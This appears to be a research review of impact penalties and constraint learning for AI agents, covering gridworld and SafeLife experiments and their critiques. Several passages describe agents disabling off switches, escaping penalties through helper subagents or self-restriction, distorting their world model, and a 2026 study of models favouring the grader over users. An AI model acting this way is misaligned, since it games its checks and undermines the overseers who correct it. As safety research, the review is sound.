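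## Have impact penalties reduced side effects in experiments?

Researchers have tested impact penalties mainly in two kinds of simulation, gridworlds and a game called SafeLife. Gridworlds are small maps, usually with a few dozen states and one thing that the agent can damage. SafeLife has billions of states, and damage can spread. In both, researchers judge the agent by a safety score that it does not receive during training. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022.

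### Three baselines and three measures

In a revised version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. The test worlds were the sushi restaurant, the conveyor belt with the vase, the room where the agent can push a box into a corner, and a world where the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables an off switch. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

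| Baseline | Deviation measure | Takes the sushi? | Puts the vase back? | Pushes the box into the corner? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | no | no | yes | no |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or AUP | yes | no | no | no |
| Inaction from the start | Unreachability | no | only if γᵣ < 1 | yes | no |
| Inaction from the start | Relative reachability, losses only | no | only if γᵣ < 1 | no | yes |
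| Inaction from the start | AUP, losses only | no | sometimes | no | yes |
| Inaction from the start | Relative reachability or AUP, all changes | no | yes | no | no |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | no | no | yes | not tested |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or AUP | no | no | no | not tested |

An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and almost always kept the vase safe, but it pushed the box into the corner. The box task therefore tests whether a penalty prevents harm, and the sushi and vase tasks mainly test whether a penalty causes new harm.

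No combination tried in all four worlds passed every test. With γᵣ = 1, relative reachability ignores how long it takes to undo a change. If it also counts only losses, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by putting it back. But that agent disabled the off switch. When the measure also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone but put the vase back. Stepwise inaction did best in the first three worlds. Krakovna and colleagues did not try it in the fourth because their way of simulating futures works only in deterministic environments.

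The successes also depended on how the researchers chose the penalty weight. In each world they tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the highest hidden score, which measures both task performance and safety. A designer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly and wouldn't need an impact penalty. The successes therefore show that a good weight exists, but not that a designer could find it without that score.

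The failures are stronger evidence, because they happened even at the best of the eight weights. The agent loses no reward by putting the vase back, so even a tiny weight makes doing so worthwhile. No weight on the unreachability penalty can protect the box, because both routes get the same penalty.

### Changing one part of AUP at a time

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with a single default penalty weight of 0.67. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person walking back and forth, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 from the hidden score. They drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random for each run and changed one design choice at a time.

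| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Full AUP: stepwise inaction, all changes, simulated futures | none |
| AUP that compares only one step ahead | off switch |
| AUP that counts only losses | off switch |
| AUP with inaction from the start as the baseline | vase |
| AUP with the starting state as the baseline | off switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability with inaction from the start, losses only | off switch, vase |
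| No penalty | crate, person, off switch |

In the off-switch world, the agent can complete its task only by disabling the switch, so it must give up the task to pass the test. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and counted all changes. If so, full AUP did better here because of those two choices, not because its auxiliary rewards measure impact better than reachable states do.

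The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. The penalty's weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues could choose a weight as high as 300, and Turner and colleagues report that their agent also left the switch alone at weights above 1. But at those weights, their agent didn't reach the goal in any of the worlds.

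Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate, which supports the idea that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, at least on a map this small. If those abilities were unrelated, the agent would need a huge number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't trap the crate". The full version of AUP had a perfect model of each world, which let it look nine steps ahead. The version without a model failed the off-switch test.

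### Future tasks and late corrections

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight at which the agent still earned the full reward for its task, which a designer could find without knowing the side effects. They tested the future-task reward on the sushi and box tasks, a task with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins from behind two or three boxes. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck.

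Without an extra reward, the agent broke the vase and trapped every box. A reward for being able to return to the starting state protected only the vase, because collecting a coin is irreversible and the agent immediately lost that reward when it did so. With the future-task reward, the agent caused no side effects with the vase, the single box or the two-box puzzle. It left the sushi alone only if it got no reward for future tasks that would have been impossible if it had done nothing.

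The calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A small neural network that estimated the reward could handle it, but was less reliable. With the network, the agent trapped an average of 0.53 boxes out of two and 1.04 out of three, and broke the vase in about 12% of episodes. It took the sushi in about 5% of episodes, compared with 64% when it got credit for every future task. For this experiment, Krakovna and colleagues accepted weights that reduced the agent's task reward by up to 10%.

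*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) tested the theory that an agent should keep its options open because someone may correct its goal later. Turner and colleagues let an agent act for ten steps, then gave it a new goal and calculated how well it could do from there. They compared AUP with an agent that pursued only the original reward. AUP scored higher on 78% of 1,000 random goals in the world with the crate, but on only 49% in the world with the walking person, and they do not know why the second figure was so low.

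They also tested the designers' intended goal of reaching the target without the side effect. AUP led by 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the world with the walking person. When they reversed this goal, so that the side effect earned a reward, AUP trailed by only 2 and 20 points. An agent that has spared the crate can still push it into the corner later, but an agent that has trapped it there can't get it out. In the world with the walking person, AUP helped a great deal with one important goal but not with a typical random one. That is awkward for the theory, because AUP protects the important goal only indirectly, by preserving the agent's ability to pursue random ones.

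### A game in which damage spreads

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. A row of three living cells, for example, keeps flipping between horizontal and vertical. If an agent removes one end of the row, the other two cells each have only one living neighbour and die. Cells next to the agent stay frozen, so the damage may appear only after the agent has moved on.

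The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy adjacent cells. It earns three points for each living cell it adds in a blue area and one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns have no effect on the reward, but they are fragile and often in the way. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

The side-effect score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. It measures the least movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A cell one square out of place adds about 0.2, and a missing cell adds 1. Because patterns can keep changing, Wainwright and Eckersley average each arrangement over 1,000 further steps. They warn against training on this score, since the agent would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

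Their own agents paid a simple penalty for every cell, of any colour, that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. On levels without spawners, a penalty of 1 per cell reduced the damage to green patterns from 35% of the possible maximum to 21% when the agent had to create patterns, and it completed 42% of the task instead of 48%. The results were much worse when the agent had to remove red cells on levels with spawners:

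| Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow score is typically about 0.1 even when the agent touches nothing, because spawners act at random. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent destroyed new yellow cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state, just as the agent in the restaurant takes the sushi. With a penalty of 1.5, it did almost nothing. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage.

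### AUP in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife. In gridworlds, researchers can give every state its own random reward, but SafeLife has far too many states for an agent to learn such a reward. The paper instead used one auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network that had no information about the task or the green cells.

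The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images. From these images, the network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number that preserved as much of the image as possible. This number served as the auxiliary reward, although it had no particular meaning. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for it, and the last 3.9 million learning the actual task with the AUP penalty. During this stage the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1, which gave the agent time to learn the task before the penalty for side effects became large.

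The table compares AUP with an agent trained the same way but without a penalty. The last column describes an agent with a naive penalty, much like Wainwright and Eckersley's, on the distance from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | Naive distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | slightly higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
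| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The naive penalty prevented more damage than AUP on two of the four tasks, neither of which had spawners. The agent caused nearly every change to the grid in those tasks, so penalizing all change was close to penalizing side effects. But the naive penalty also discouraged harmless changes, such as moving a crate the agent could move back. With spawners, the naive agent wandered around erratically, while AUP more than halved the damage and earned more reward than the agent without a penalty.

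The penalty could raise these agents' reward only because they were far from playing perfectly. Turner and colleagues suspect that the AUP penalty also guided learning, since agents improved faster once it applied. On the task with many green cells, however, AUP was less successful and also slower, with episodes averaging about 780 steps, compared with 472 without a penalty.

The 27.8% figure may overstate how well AUP works. In separate runs on the same task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and each agent trained on only eight of them. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on those same levels, so the four main results do not measure how AUP would perform on new ones. In another part of the study, which used a new level for every episode, some versions of AUP still reduced side effects substantially without losing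 reward.

Turner and colleagues adjusted their settings only on the easiest task and kept them for the other three, which is a fairer test than choosing a new weight for each world. But the penalty's weight still mattered a lot. When its final value was 0.5 instead of 0.1, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than agents with one, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why.

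*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020), another SafeLife study, did use new levels. It trained one agent only to avoid side effects and a second to do the task, penalizing the second for choosing actions very differently from the first. The first agent could learn on one task and then, without further training, guide an agent on another. On levels with red cells and spawners, an agent with an ordinary impact penalty did little damage but failed the task, whereas the guided agents learned it.

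However, the safe agent learned from SafeLife's own step-by-step signal of side effects. In any other environment, a designer would have to supply that signal. Miret and colleagues also kept the version of each agent that did best on the test levels, and report that the results depended strongly on the settings.

### Few tests since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a replication of AUP's SafeLife results, or a larger test of the same kind, in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent experiment, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is small. It uses gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a drowning child. The agent's only task is to reach a goal, and it can smash any vat in its way. A penalty similar to AUP raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99% on one map, but only from 50% to 67% on another.

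When there was a person in the vat, the same penalty almost always kept the agent from rescuing them. The rescue rate fell from 99% of episodes without the penalty to 0.3% with it. The agent without the penalty rescued the person only because the vat stood on its shortest path. Adding a reward for the trapped person's welfare brought the rate back above 99%, so the agent needed a separate incentive to cause damage that people would want.

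Other recent work uses the old test worlds to test different methods. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the box in the corner, where the shortcut earns 45 points instead of 43 but has a hidden score of only 35. The paper's method relies on warnings of danger instead of an impact penalty. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses the same kind of puzzle to test rewards based on temporal logic rules.

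### From small worlds to larger ones

Failures in gridworlds are better evidence about richer environments than successes are. If a penalty gives an agent an incentive to take a diner's sushi on a small grid, it gives the same incentive in any larger world with a similar situation. The yellow cells in SafeLife confirm this for the starting-state baseline. A success on a small grid shows only that the agent had no better way to reduce its penalty there, and a larger world offers many more ways.

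SafeLife provides some evidence that AUP can work with billions of states and a learned estimate of its penalty. But in SafeLife the agent can always do nothing, and it can directly affect only nearby cells. Turner and colleagues point out that some environments have no do-nothing action, and that an agent's distant effects might not show up in its auxiliary Q-values. SafeLife also has nobody who reacts to what the agent does, as people in a house would.

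Another limitation is that Turner and colleagues' safety score counted only damage to green cells, so it could miss harm elsewhere. Wainwright and Eckersley's agent with a penalty of 0.5 did less damage to green cells than their agent without a penalty, but it wiped out most of the yellow cells.

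## Where do impact penalties fail, and would they hold for more capable agents?

The agents in gridworlds and SafeLife could do little more than walk, push things and change nearby cells. An agent that can forecast the weather, build machines or persuade people has more ways to do harm, and more ways to keep its measured impact low while doing it. Most objections to impact penalties concern these more capable agents, but choosing the penalty's weight is a problem even for simple agents.

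### Lowering the weight until the agent moves

Suppose a robot can do nothing, deliver a box carefully, or deliver several boxes at once and wreck the building. The careful plan has a reward of 5 and an impact of 1. The destructive plan has a reward of 10. The robot maximises reward minus λ times impact. Its designer starts with a λ of 16, at which it does nothing, and halves the weight until it moves. The result depends on how large an impact the measure assigns to the destructive plan:

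| Impact of the destructive plan | λ = 8 | λ = 4 | Weights that produce the careful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | does nothing | careful | 0.56 to 5 |
| 2.1 | does nothing | destructive | 4.55 to 5 |
| 1.5 | does nothing | destructive | none |

In the second row, a safe weight exists, but halving skips over it. Armstrong and Levinstein warned of this danger. According to Lindner and colleagues, any fixed step can miss the safe range, and so can other common tuning procedures. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice that the safe range was skipped, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

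Turner replied in 2020 that the penalty's weight matters less if the impact measure is good. If every catastrophic plan has, say, ten times the impact of the most disruptive plan people would want, a designer who lowers the weight slowly will get a useful plan before a catastrophic one. Schimpf and Fluri, who reviewed relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward for the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, consider Turner's guarantees of this kind very promising.

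The first row of the table meets the tenfold condition. But a safe weight exists in this example only if the ratio of the two impacts is larger than the ratio of the two rewards. If the destructive plan had a reward of 60 instead of 10, an impact ten times as large would not be enough. Armstrong and Levinstein's design caps the task score, which keeps the ratio of rewards from growing without limit.

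A designer could also derive the weight λ from something easier to state. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, derives it from the probability p that someone corrects the agent's goal at each step, but only in the delayed-specification game, where the agent can't influence the correction. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can also be read as a Lagrange multiplier. The designer then sets a limit on impact, and an algorithm looks for the weight that enforces it. But it is hard to know what limit to set. An owner can say how many broken vases are tolerable, but few people could say whether an average change of 0.2 in thirty random Q-values is.

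### A robot that changes the weather

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny disturbances grow into large differences. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, which may change where and when it rains a year later.

Suppose an impact penalty counts how many of 1,001 facts differ from what they would have been if the robot had done nothing. One is whether the vase is whole, and the others are whether it rains in each of 1,000 towns on a certain day next year, with rain as likely as not in each. About 500 of the rain facts will differ whichever route the robot takes. Delivering the box through the hall is worth 8.1 to the robot, so it will move only if the penalty's weight, λ, is below about 0.016. At that weight, breaking the vase adds less than 0.02 to the penalty, while taking the detour through the dining room lowers the delivery's value by 0.81. The robot therefore either stands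 still or breaks the vase.

Lindner and colleagues call the first of these outcomes an inaction incentive. It arises when the environment is sensitive to actions that almost every task requires, such as moving. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, matters less because the robot usually doesn't need them.

Better forecasting makes the problem worse. A robot with a crude model of the weather would predict the same rain in both futures, so the 500 changes would not appear in its penalty. Designers can't simply keep the forecasts crude, because the robot needs good ones to foresee real side effects. Describing the world in less detail doesn't help much either, because a storm is visible even in a coarse description, and an advanced system may refine its description to predict better.

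Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of single futures. Birds, cars and slammed doors also disturb the air, and the robot can't predict them all. Averaged over these disturbances, the chance of rain in each town is 50% whether or not the robot crosses the room, so the 500 changes disappear from the penalty. The chance that the vase is whole still falls from 1 to 0. Lindner and colleagues recommend developing this idea, but when they wrote, they knew of no impact penalty that implemented it.

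The remedy works as long as the agent can't predict the other disturbances. An agent that could predict them all would again assign each town a probability of rain near 0 or 1, and its own movements would seem to determine where it rains. No agent is likely to forecast rain a year ahead, but the same effect could appear over a few days or in a financial market.

Schimpf and Fluri have the opposite worry, that forecasts will be too poor. Relative reachability and AUP both rely on simulated futures to catch delayed effects, and errors in a simulation accumulate. The problem is worst for the future-task reward, because its baseline is simulated from the moment the agent starts, while a stepwise baseline restarts at each step. They conclude that even an agent with complete knowledge of human values would cause side effects it did not foresee.

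AUP is less sensitive to chaotic effects than a penalty that counts changed facts, since rain in a distant town barely changes how well a household robot could pursue most goals. This would not hold for an agent whose auxiliary goals involve farming or shipping.

### When a large change is welcome

A penalty on the size of a change discourages an agent from curing a common disease as well as from causing an epidemic, because either would change millions of lives. If the cure is the agent's task, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. But an agent that comes across the cure while doing something else gets no reward for it, so the penalty still discourages it, as with the free way to remove carbon dioxide.

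Schimpf and Fluri argue that none of the three methods they reviewed can tell good large effects from bad ones. Designers can exempt a welcome effect by rewarding it, but they can't list every welcome effect in advance, just as they can't list every harm.

An agent that prevents a disaster can even lose its incentive to avoid side effects. Schimpf and Fluri give an example for the future-task reward, which uses an imaginary second agent. They suppose that the baseline is to do nothing and that a hostile AI system will then destroy the Earth, leaving the imaginary agent able to complete almost no task. The real agent prevents the attack but gets no credit for keeping any task possible, so the reward no longer discourages it from causing damage.

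The same thing can happen in a house. If a robot turns off a tap that would have flooded the living room and ruined everything in it, the robot can then smash the furniture without losing any of its extra reward. Relative reachability with inaction from the start has the same flaw. Stepwise inaction avoids it because, once the tap is off, doing nothing would leave the furniture intact.

Impact penalties are appealing because they might work even if attempts to teach an agent human values fail. A designer could build a judgement of good and bad into the deviation measure, but the measure would then depend on those values and would fail if the attempts to teach them failed.

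Naiff and Goel think that an agent could learn what people consider a large change more easily than what they consider a good one. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event, but not that it was a good idea. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, the agent can use the highest estimate anyone gives, since overestimating an impact makes it less useful but not more dangerous. The agent can also rely on proxies for what people care about. Few people value the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would be a reliable sign that much else had changed.

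This makes the size of a change easier to measure, but the cure still counts as a large one. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. The designer would then judge the cure on its merits, which helps if they can understand the agent's proposal and have time to answer.

### The helper that the penalty does not count

AUP is supposed to stop an agent from gaining power. Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can get around this by building a second agent, and he explains how with a small example in the blog post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*.

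A robot in a long corridor earns a reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can jump anywhere from then on. Teleportation stands for great power. To keep the robot from gaining it, the designer uses AUP with one auxiliary reward, for standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

If the robot is k moves from the nearest teleporter, the highest value it can achieve on the auxiliary goal is γᵏ⁺¹. It starts two moves away, so with γ = 0.9 this value is 0.729. A step towards the teleporter would raise it to 0.81, and a step away would lower it to 0.656. Both changes incur a penalty. If the penalty's weight is large enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and reaches the blue button without gaining the power to teleport.

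Now suppose that the parts of a second robot are lying nearby. The first robot can do the following:

1. It assembles the helper without leaving its place. Its own quickest way to the red button is still two moves and a jump, so the value stays at 0.729 and there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then go to the blue button. Because of the delay, switching the helper on doesn't change how quickly the first robot could reach the red button.
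3. It switches the helper on and does nothing from then on. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so it is zero whatever the helper does.
4. The helper walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button, which earns the first robot its reward.

This is worthwhile if walking to the button would take more than five turns longer than building the helper, which waits two turns and then needs two moves and a jump.

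The trick works because the Q-values describe what the first robot could achieve if it pursued the auxiliary goal itself. The helper's abilities affect these values only if the first robot can use them. If the first robot could order the helper to carry it to the red button at once, its Q-value would rise. To avoid this, it has to give up some control over the helper.

An agent can also get around the penalty without a helper. In a longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong points out that, in general, an agent can lower a penalty on its future abilities by restricting its own future actions. A robot that disables its own steering can walk straight past the red button, because it could not turn towards the button if it tried. Naiff and Goel mention a variation in which the agent persuades a person to do what it must not do itself.

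How free the helper is depends on the baseline. In Armstrong's analysis, stepwise inaction with no simulated futures leaves it completely free, although stepwise inaction did best in most of the gridworld tests. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the helper must keep the first robot's abilities close to their original level. A penalty on losses still works in that case, but a penalty on gains mostly doesn't. Simulated futures in which the agent does nothing have a similar effect, because the first robot also does nothing once the helper is running.

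Even where a penalty on losses otherwise works, it constrains more powerful agents less. Naiff and Goel note that a very powerful agent can make large changes and still keep all its options. If γᵣ is 1, a robot that could rebuild any vase perfectly would receive no penalty for breaking one.

### Proposed repairs

The obvious repair, counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own, requires the designer to define a helper. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. The boulder's momentum prevents it from turning towards the button, just as a helper's fixed programming can prevent it from turning. It is hard to say why "what it could have done" should make sense for the helper but not for the boulder.

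Another option is to measure facts about the world instead of anyone's abilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did with air pressure and share prices. A change then counts the same whether the agent or a helper causes it. But this kind of measure is the most sensitive to chaos, and someone has to choose which facts to measure.

In 2020 Turner proposed using the agent's own task reward as the only auxiliary reward and penalising the agent for becoming better able to earn it. A helper that is useful for the task should raise this ability, so the agent could no longer hide the gain. Armstrong described a way around this too, although Turner credits Ofer with pointing it out first. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work if the helper is finished on schedule, but to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. At each step, building the helper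 then leads to the same expected reward as pausing, so building appears to add nothing.

Krakovna objected that Turner's version also measures the wrong thing. If an agent's task is to design viruses in a laboratory, the penalty applies to reading biology textbooks, because this makes the agent better at the task, but might not apply to letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. Turner accepted that the new equations did not work as well as hoped, but still thought an agent's own ability to reach its goal was worth measuring in very capable systems.

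These examples show on paper that the formulas have gaps, but Armstrong did not train an agent to see whether it would find the trick. How soon a learning agent would discover such a gap depends on what it can build and how widely it searches.

### Other people's options

A penalty on the agent's own power protects people only if they lose options when the agent gains them, and not when the agent's options stay the same. The robot that pockets the only key to a workshop violates this condition because it takes options from others without gaining any itself. This is why Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, and the 2026 proposal based on Hinton's mother-child comparison, look directly at the effects on others.

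A measure of people's options needs a model of what people know. Suppose the robot hides the key in one of 100 drawers. Someone who knew the right drawer could fetch the key in one step, so with γ = 0.99 the value of this option is 0.99. Someone who didn't know, and opened the drawers in random order, would get an average value of only 0.63. The usual formulas would miss this loss because they assume people always act optimally, as if they knew where the key was.

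Penalising both gains and losses in other people's abilities can also give an agent a reason to hold people back. One commenter on Armstrong's longer post considered closing the loophole that helpers exploit by dropping the comparison with doing nothing from the AUP formula. Because the formula can't distinguish a helper from a person, the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals.

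Counting only losses removes that incentive, but people's options can conflict. A robot that locks the medicine cabinet takes an option away from a toddler and gives the parents some peace of mind. If it follows Naiff and Goel's cautious rule of using the highest estimate of impact that anyone gives, it may leave the cabinet open. If it averages the estimates instead, it may sacrifice one person's options for another's. Resolving the conflict requires someone to judge which options matter, because the measure alone doesn't determine that.

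### What training with a penalty teaches

All these arguments are about an agent that maximises reward minus penalty, but a trained agent may not do that. In a common type of training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if a high reward followed it and less likely if a low one did. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat the reward as the agent's goal. On this view, the reward determines how strongly each experience changes the agent, and the agent may end up with habits or aims that only resemble the formula.

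Suppose a robot trains in 50 houses with a penalty for breaking things. It might learn to preserve its options, to walk around anything made of china, or to be careful whenever its designers could be measuring its impact. All three would score well in the training houses, but they would lead to different behaviour in a house full of glass ornaments where nobody is measuring impact.

There is evidence that training can teach models to please whoever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reason that a reward-seeking model should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. But a model that adopts a style of code after learning that the grader likes it may be assuming that users like it too. They therefore trained models on synthetic documents in which the grader wanted one thing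 and the users or developers wanted another. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, and the later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

The experiment did not involve impact penalties, and it tested o3, a language model, rather than a household robot. But an impact penalty is part of an agent's score, so an agent with the same tendency might limit its impact only where it expected the score to count.

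Naiff and Goel describe a related danger for agents that plan with their own model of the world. The agent uses this model to calculate its impact, so it could lower the penalty by distorting the model until a harmful plan looked harmless. They think the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive for ordinary cheating on a reward, because a distorted model would also free the agent to pursue its real goal.

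Another problem is that an agent has to learn reachability or auxiliary Q-values before the penalty can work, as Schimpf and Fluri point out. Values learned in a simulator may be wrong in the real world, but an agent that learns them in the real world has no reliable protection in the meantime.

Imperfect training can also make an agent safer than the theory predicts. An agent that doesn't search every possible plan may never find one that involves building a helper, even if that plan is optimal. Gaps in the formulas therefore matter more as agents get better at searching.

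### How the researchers judge the approach

Lindner and colleagues concluded in their 2021 review that impact penalties are a promising idea with fundamental unsolved problems. Two years later, Naiff and Goel called the approach promising at least in the medium term, but found that even defining low impact raised many difficulties. They wanted researchers to test the methods on agents with imperfect models of the world, a case that most of the theory leaves out.

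Turner's view changed more. In 2020, Turner gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, but only for agents less capable than people. Turner gave a 25% chance that any simple formula could prevent catastrophes, even if the agent pursued the objective it was given.

In a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that AUP does not deal with inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system adopts the objective its designers trained it on. Turner had also come to think that maximising an objective was the wrong way to get the kinds of alignment people would want from a transformative AI system. A system that maximises an objective considers all the outcomes it could bring about and works out which is best under the rule it has been given.

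## Can constraints be learned from people or stated in plain language?

Impact penalties are meant to work without any knowledge of what people value, but an agent can instead try to learn what they value. People show what they want protected when they take detours, keep their homes in order, judge what others do, answer questions and write down rules. An agent can infer constraints from each of these, but they usually provide the least evidence about rare and serious harms.

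### What people avoid although it would pay

Suppose the owner carries ten boxes from the kitchen to the study and goes through the dining room every time, although the hall is one move shorter. Someone who knows the owner wants to be quick could guess that something rules out the hall. This is inverse constraint learning, in which the agent knows the reward and has to work out the constraint.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate which constraint best explains the routes people took. They assume that people are roughly efficient, so the probability of a route is proportional to eᴿ, where R is its reward. Forbidding a route redistributes its probability among the remaining routes. The best constraint is the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any route that somebody took.

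Suppose there is also a route through the garden, and that R is minus the number of moves. The route through the hall takes 3 moves, the one through the dining room takes 4 and the one through the garden takes 7.

| Forbidden | Chance of choosing the dining room once | Chance of choosing it ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | about 2 in a million |
| Garden | 27% | about 2 in a million |
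| Hall | 95% | 62% |
| Hall and garden | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the hall explains nearly everything. Forbidding the garden as well fits even better, but the owner may avoid the garden only because that route is longer. Scobee and Sastry note that if any set of constraints is possible, the best fit always forbids everything nobody demonstrated. Their algorithm therefore adds one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains most, and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. With their chosen threshold, it would forbid the hall but not the garden.

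The ten trips also don't show why the owner avoids the hall. A ban on entering it, a ban on passing close to a vase and a ban on turning left out of the kitchen all exclude the same route, but they no longer would if the owner moved the vase. There may also be no ban, and the owner may just like the view from the dining room. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. These methods therefore usually take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints.

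In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty squares. In a simulated grid, it inferred fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations, but it missed a real one, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way even without the ban.

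That last failure matters most for safety. Demonstrations provide evidence of a constraint only when obeying it makes the demonstrator give up a better way to do the task. The owner never sets fire to the curtains, but someone carrying a box has no reason to do that anyway, so the algorithm infers no rule against it. Scobee and Sastry also require every demonstration to respect a constraint, so a single careful trip through the hall would rule out the ban on entering it.

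Their algorithm needs a list of states and a model of how actions change them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that rates each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to maximize its reward under the current ratings. Then the network lowers its ratings for what the agent does but the expert doesn't. An extra term pushes all ratings towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

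One experiment tested whether a constraint learned from one robot would work for another. A simulated four-legged robot learned from an expert not to go too far backwards, and the researchers gave the learned constraint to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert. Constraints from two simpler learning methods also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the robots received less reward than robots trained with no constraint at all.

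More recent work learns other kinds of rules. *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal logic formulas, which can express the order of events. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns the barrier for a safety filter from demonstrations.

### Inferring care from an intact vase

An agent may be able to learn something about people's preferences even if it has never seen anyone act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged the places where robots work. If a vase in a busy hall is still whole, the people who live there have probably taken care not to break it.

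Suppose a careless person would knock the vase over on 10% of trips through the hall, and a careful one on 1%. After 20 trips, the chance that the vase is still whole is 12% for the careless person and 82% for the careful one, so an intact vase is nearly seven times as likely if the person is careful. After 100 trips, it is more than 10,000 times as likely. If the person never goes near the vase, it stays whole either way and the robot learns nothing.

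In general, the agent looks for the reward weights θ that make the state it finds, s₀, most probable:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ that could have ended in s₀. The agent then adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task. This penalizes breaking the vase rather than imposing a strict constraint.

Unlike an impact penalty, this method can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. In one small test world, a toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and the robot's only stated task is to reach a door. An agent using the relative reachability penalty let the train stop, because the penalty counts using up a battery as a loss. Shah and colleagues' agent found the train running and one battery gone, inferred that the owner wanted the train to run, and supplied the other battery.

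Shah and colleagues' agent passed five of the six tests. In the sixth, the vase was directly in the agent's way but far from any route the owner would have taken, and the agent broke it. Relative reachability protected that vase. Shah and colleagues' agent also protected it when the agent didn't know where the owner had started, because it then considered some histories in which the owner had walked past the vase.

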